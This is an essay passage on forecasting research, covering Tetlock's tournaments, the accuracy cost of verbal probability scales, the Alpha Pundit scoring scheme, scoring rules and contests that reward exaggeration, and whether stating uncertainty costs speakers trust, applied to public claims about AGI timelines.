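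The psychologist Philip Tetlock has spent much of his career trying to get experts to make predictions specific enough to be proven wrong. In *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), he and his colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 10% to 90%. Forecasters whose predictions seem to have failed can also say that the event almost happened, or that it will still happen and only their timing was off. Anyone whose predicted date for AGI has passed can use the second defense.

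Between 1984 and 2003, Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts. Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock on Forecasting* quotes his summary that the experts were often only slightly more accurate than chance and usually less accurate than simple extrapolation. Those with the biggest media profiles tended to do worse than their lesser-known colleagues. This is a reason not to treat a speaker's prominence as evidence of accuracy, though it doesn't show that fame makes people forecast badly.

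These results alarmed US intelligence officials, and from 2011 to 2015 the research agency IARPA ran forecasting tournaments on questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. In randomized trials on its own volunteers, the project found that teamwork and an hour of training each improved accuracy. The best 2% continued to outperform the rest in later years, so their results were not just luck.

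The best-known claim from the tournaments, that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with classified information by 30%, overstates the superforecasters' advantage. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* reports that the comparison used the project's best method of combining forecasts, and that part of the lead came from that method. When both groups traded in prediction markets, they did about equally well. Matching analysts who had classified information is still impressive, but it is a poor basis for assuming that superforecasters know more about AGI than specialists do.

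The tournaments also gave researchers enough data to test whether stating probabilities as numbers is worth the effort. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) opens with an example of a verbal estimate that was misunderstood. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion would succeed at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success". The officer who wrote the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favorable.

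Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made on 380 tournament questions and rounded them to match common verbal scales. The phrase "we judge" gives two bins, the labels "low", "moderate" and "high confidence" give three, and the official list of phrases for US intelligence analysts gives seven. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. The loss of accuracy didn't depend on the scoring rule, or on questions with short deadlines or extreme probabilities.

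If true beliefs are spread evenly across a bin and the forecaster reports its midpoint, the average Brier score worsens by the square of the bin's width divided by 12. That is 0.021 for two bins, 0.009 for three and 0.002 for seven. The loss with seven bins is small on average but proportionally larger for rare events. Reporting a 1% risk as 7%, the midpoint of the lowest of seven bins, raises the expected score from 0.0099 to 0.0135, more than a third worse. Barbara Mellers, one of the paper's co-authors, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the most accurate and thoughtful forecasters lose the most.

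The result strongly supports replacing "possible" and "likely" with numbers in AGI claims, but it gives little reason to require more precision than "about 40%". Rounding to the nearest ten points barely reduces accuracy, and nobody has shown that forecasters can make finer distinctions about AGI. The tournament participants were volunteers who answered well-defined questions, most of which resolved within months.

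Scoring might change how people argue as well as how accurately they forecast. Mellers, Tetlock and Hal Arkes examined this in *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018). They theorized that people should become less dogmatic when they have to state their views as probabilities and then see how accurate those probabilities were. They reported that participants became more moderate in their own political attitudes and attributed more moderate attitudes to their opponents. The question is still open, and the John Templeton Foundation has since funded further work on whether tournaments moderate heated debates and which features would be responsible. It is also unclear whether the effect would extend to people whose income or public standing depends on one side of the argument.

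### What became of the Alpha Pundit challenge

Public figures rarely enter forecasting tournaments. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, called vagueness "an essential survival skill" for pundits, who know that events will surprise them and who need to keep their standing with people who share their views. He therefore proposed scoring pundits without their cooperation.

Tetlock's *Revolutionizing the Assessment of Alpha-Pundits* (2015) describes a method for scoring commentators' vague predictions. A politically balanced panel reads a commentator's article and estimates what probability each vague phrase implies. The organizers publish the estimates and invite the commentator to correct them. Superforecasters then answer the same question, and the outcome shows whose forecast was more accurate.

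One of the four trial cases was a claim by Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, that the risks "tilt heavily toward inflation rates below official targets". The panel read this as a probability of anywhere from 70% to 99% and settled on 85%. The superforecasters said 72%.

The panel's choice within that range could have decided the contest. If inflation stayed below target, Summers would score 0.02 at 85% and beat the superforecasters' 0.08, but at 70% he would score 0.09 and lose. If inflation didn't stay below target, he would lose at 85% and win at 70%. A commentator who disliked the result could say that the panel had chosen the wrong number, unless he had passed up the chance to correct it beforehand.

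In March 2016, Open Philanthropy gave Tetlock $500,000 to spend on this or his other forecasting work. It also forecast a 50% chance that the challenge or something like it would convert at least five more vague predictions by the end of that year. The grant page doesn't include the outcome.

The challenge seems to have lapsed without published results. By 2017 Tetlock was working on a competition that combined human and machine forecasts, according to 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*. Open Philanthropy's next large grant to him, described in *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock's "Making Conversations Smarter, Faster" Forecasting Project* (2017), was for a system to improve group reasoning. Open Philanthropy had warned from the start that Tetlock had little time for the challenge and that nobody involved had much experience running a large public project, but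 neither problem is a flaw in the method.

Ryan Greenblatt worked out on his own what "could", "will" and "we expect" implied in Anthropic's statements about AGI. A panel doing the same work would be harder to dismiss than a single critic, and language models have made it easy to find and sort the claims. Someone would still have to keep the project going for years.

### When scoring rewards exaggeration

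Scores only help if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting the probabilities they believe. The ordinary Brier score has that property, but platforms often modify it. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that the rule used by Good Judgment Open and several similar sites lacked this property. In some situations, a forecaster could expect a better score by entering a probability much higher than the one they believed.

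Averaging daily scores over the time a question stays open can cause this. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening on the first day and otherwise won't happen at all. If it happens, the question closes and the first day's forecast is the whole score. If it doesn't, the question stays open for 100 days, the forecaster changes to 0% on the second day, and the first forecast makes up only a hundredth of the average. With a first-day forecast of *q*, the expected score is

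$$0.1\,(1-q)^2 + 0.9\,\frac{q^2}{100}$$

The honest answer of 10% gives an expected score of 0.081, while the best-scoring answer, about 92%, gives 0.008. Questions like "Will AGI arrive by 2035?" also close early if the answer is yes, so a scoring rule that doesn't account for this would reward speakers for announcing that AGI is imminent. A log can avoid this by scoring the probability each speaker had entered on a fixed day, regardless of how long the question stayed open.

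A prize for the best score can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs, even when the scoring rule is sound. Suppose 100 people all believe that an event is 60% likely. If everyone says 60%, each has a 1% chance of winning the tie-break. If one person says 100% instead, that person wins outright if the event happens, which they believe is 60% likely. The economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen showed in a 2006 paper that winner-take-all contests make forecasts diverge in this way. Public attention resembles such a contest, because the press remembers whoever named the boldest date that came true and forgets most other forecasters.

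Ottaviani and Sørensen also found an opposite pressure on forecasters who want to look well informed. They have a reason to stay near the consensus, since an unusual forecast is more likely to come from someone with bad information. If the audience expects this and allows for it, forecasts in their model are unbiased but imprecise, much as in the cheap-talk model. A junior researcher may therefore give a forecast closer to the field's median, and a founder looking for investors one further from it, even if both have seen the same evidence.

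How much a score disciplines a speaker depends on what else the speaker stands to gain. Suppose a speaker believes a probability *p* and announces *q*. Let the benefit from attention and investment be *kq*, which rises with the announced figure, and let each full point of Brier score cost the speaker *c*. The best announcement is then

$$q = p + \frac{k}{2c}$$

up to a maximum of 100%. If *c* is five times *k*, the speaker exaggerates by 10 points. If the two are equal, the exaggeration is 50 points. For most tournament volunteers *k* is close to zero, so even a mild wish to place well keeps them honest. For the head of an AI laboratory *k* may be worth billions of dollars, while *c* is currently a little embarrassment. The tournaments' success with volunteers is therefore weak evidence that publishing scores would restrain such a person, unless investors and reporters began to act on them.

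### Does stating uncertainty cost a speaker trust?

Experiments suggest that speakers who would resist a probability standard because they expect audiences to prefer confidence are overestimating the risk. In 11 studies published in 2018, the psychologists Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons asked people to rate advisers or choose between them. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not penalize advisers for giving a range or a numerical probability. On that evidence, audiences should respond better to "40% by 2030" than to "I really don't know, maybe 2030".

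In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues similarly found that stating uncertainty about facts such as unemployment or migration figures reduced trust in the numbers and their source only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. However, the experiments used existing statistics, and readers had no strong reason to suspect the source of self-interest. Stating uncertainty may also reduce attention without reducing trust, if audiences trust a speaker who says "40%" as much as one who says "2027" but share the second speaker's clip.

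*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* reports survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to wait for further information, which should ease worries that numbers give the audience false confidence. But when the professionals had to produce the probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the weaker forecasters. A disclosure standard would require many executives and commentators to produce numerical probabilities for the first time. The Good Judgment Project's hour of training would be an easy precaution, although it has been shown to work only on questions with much nearer deadlines than AGI.
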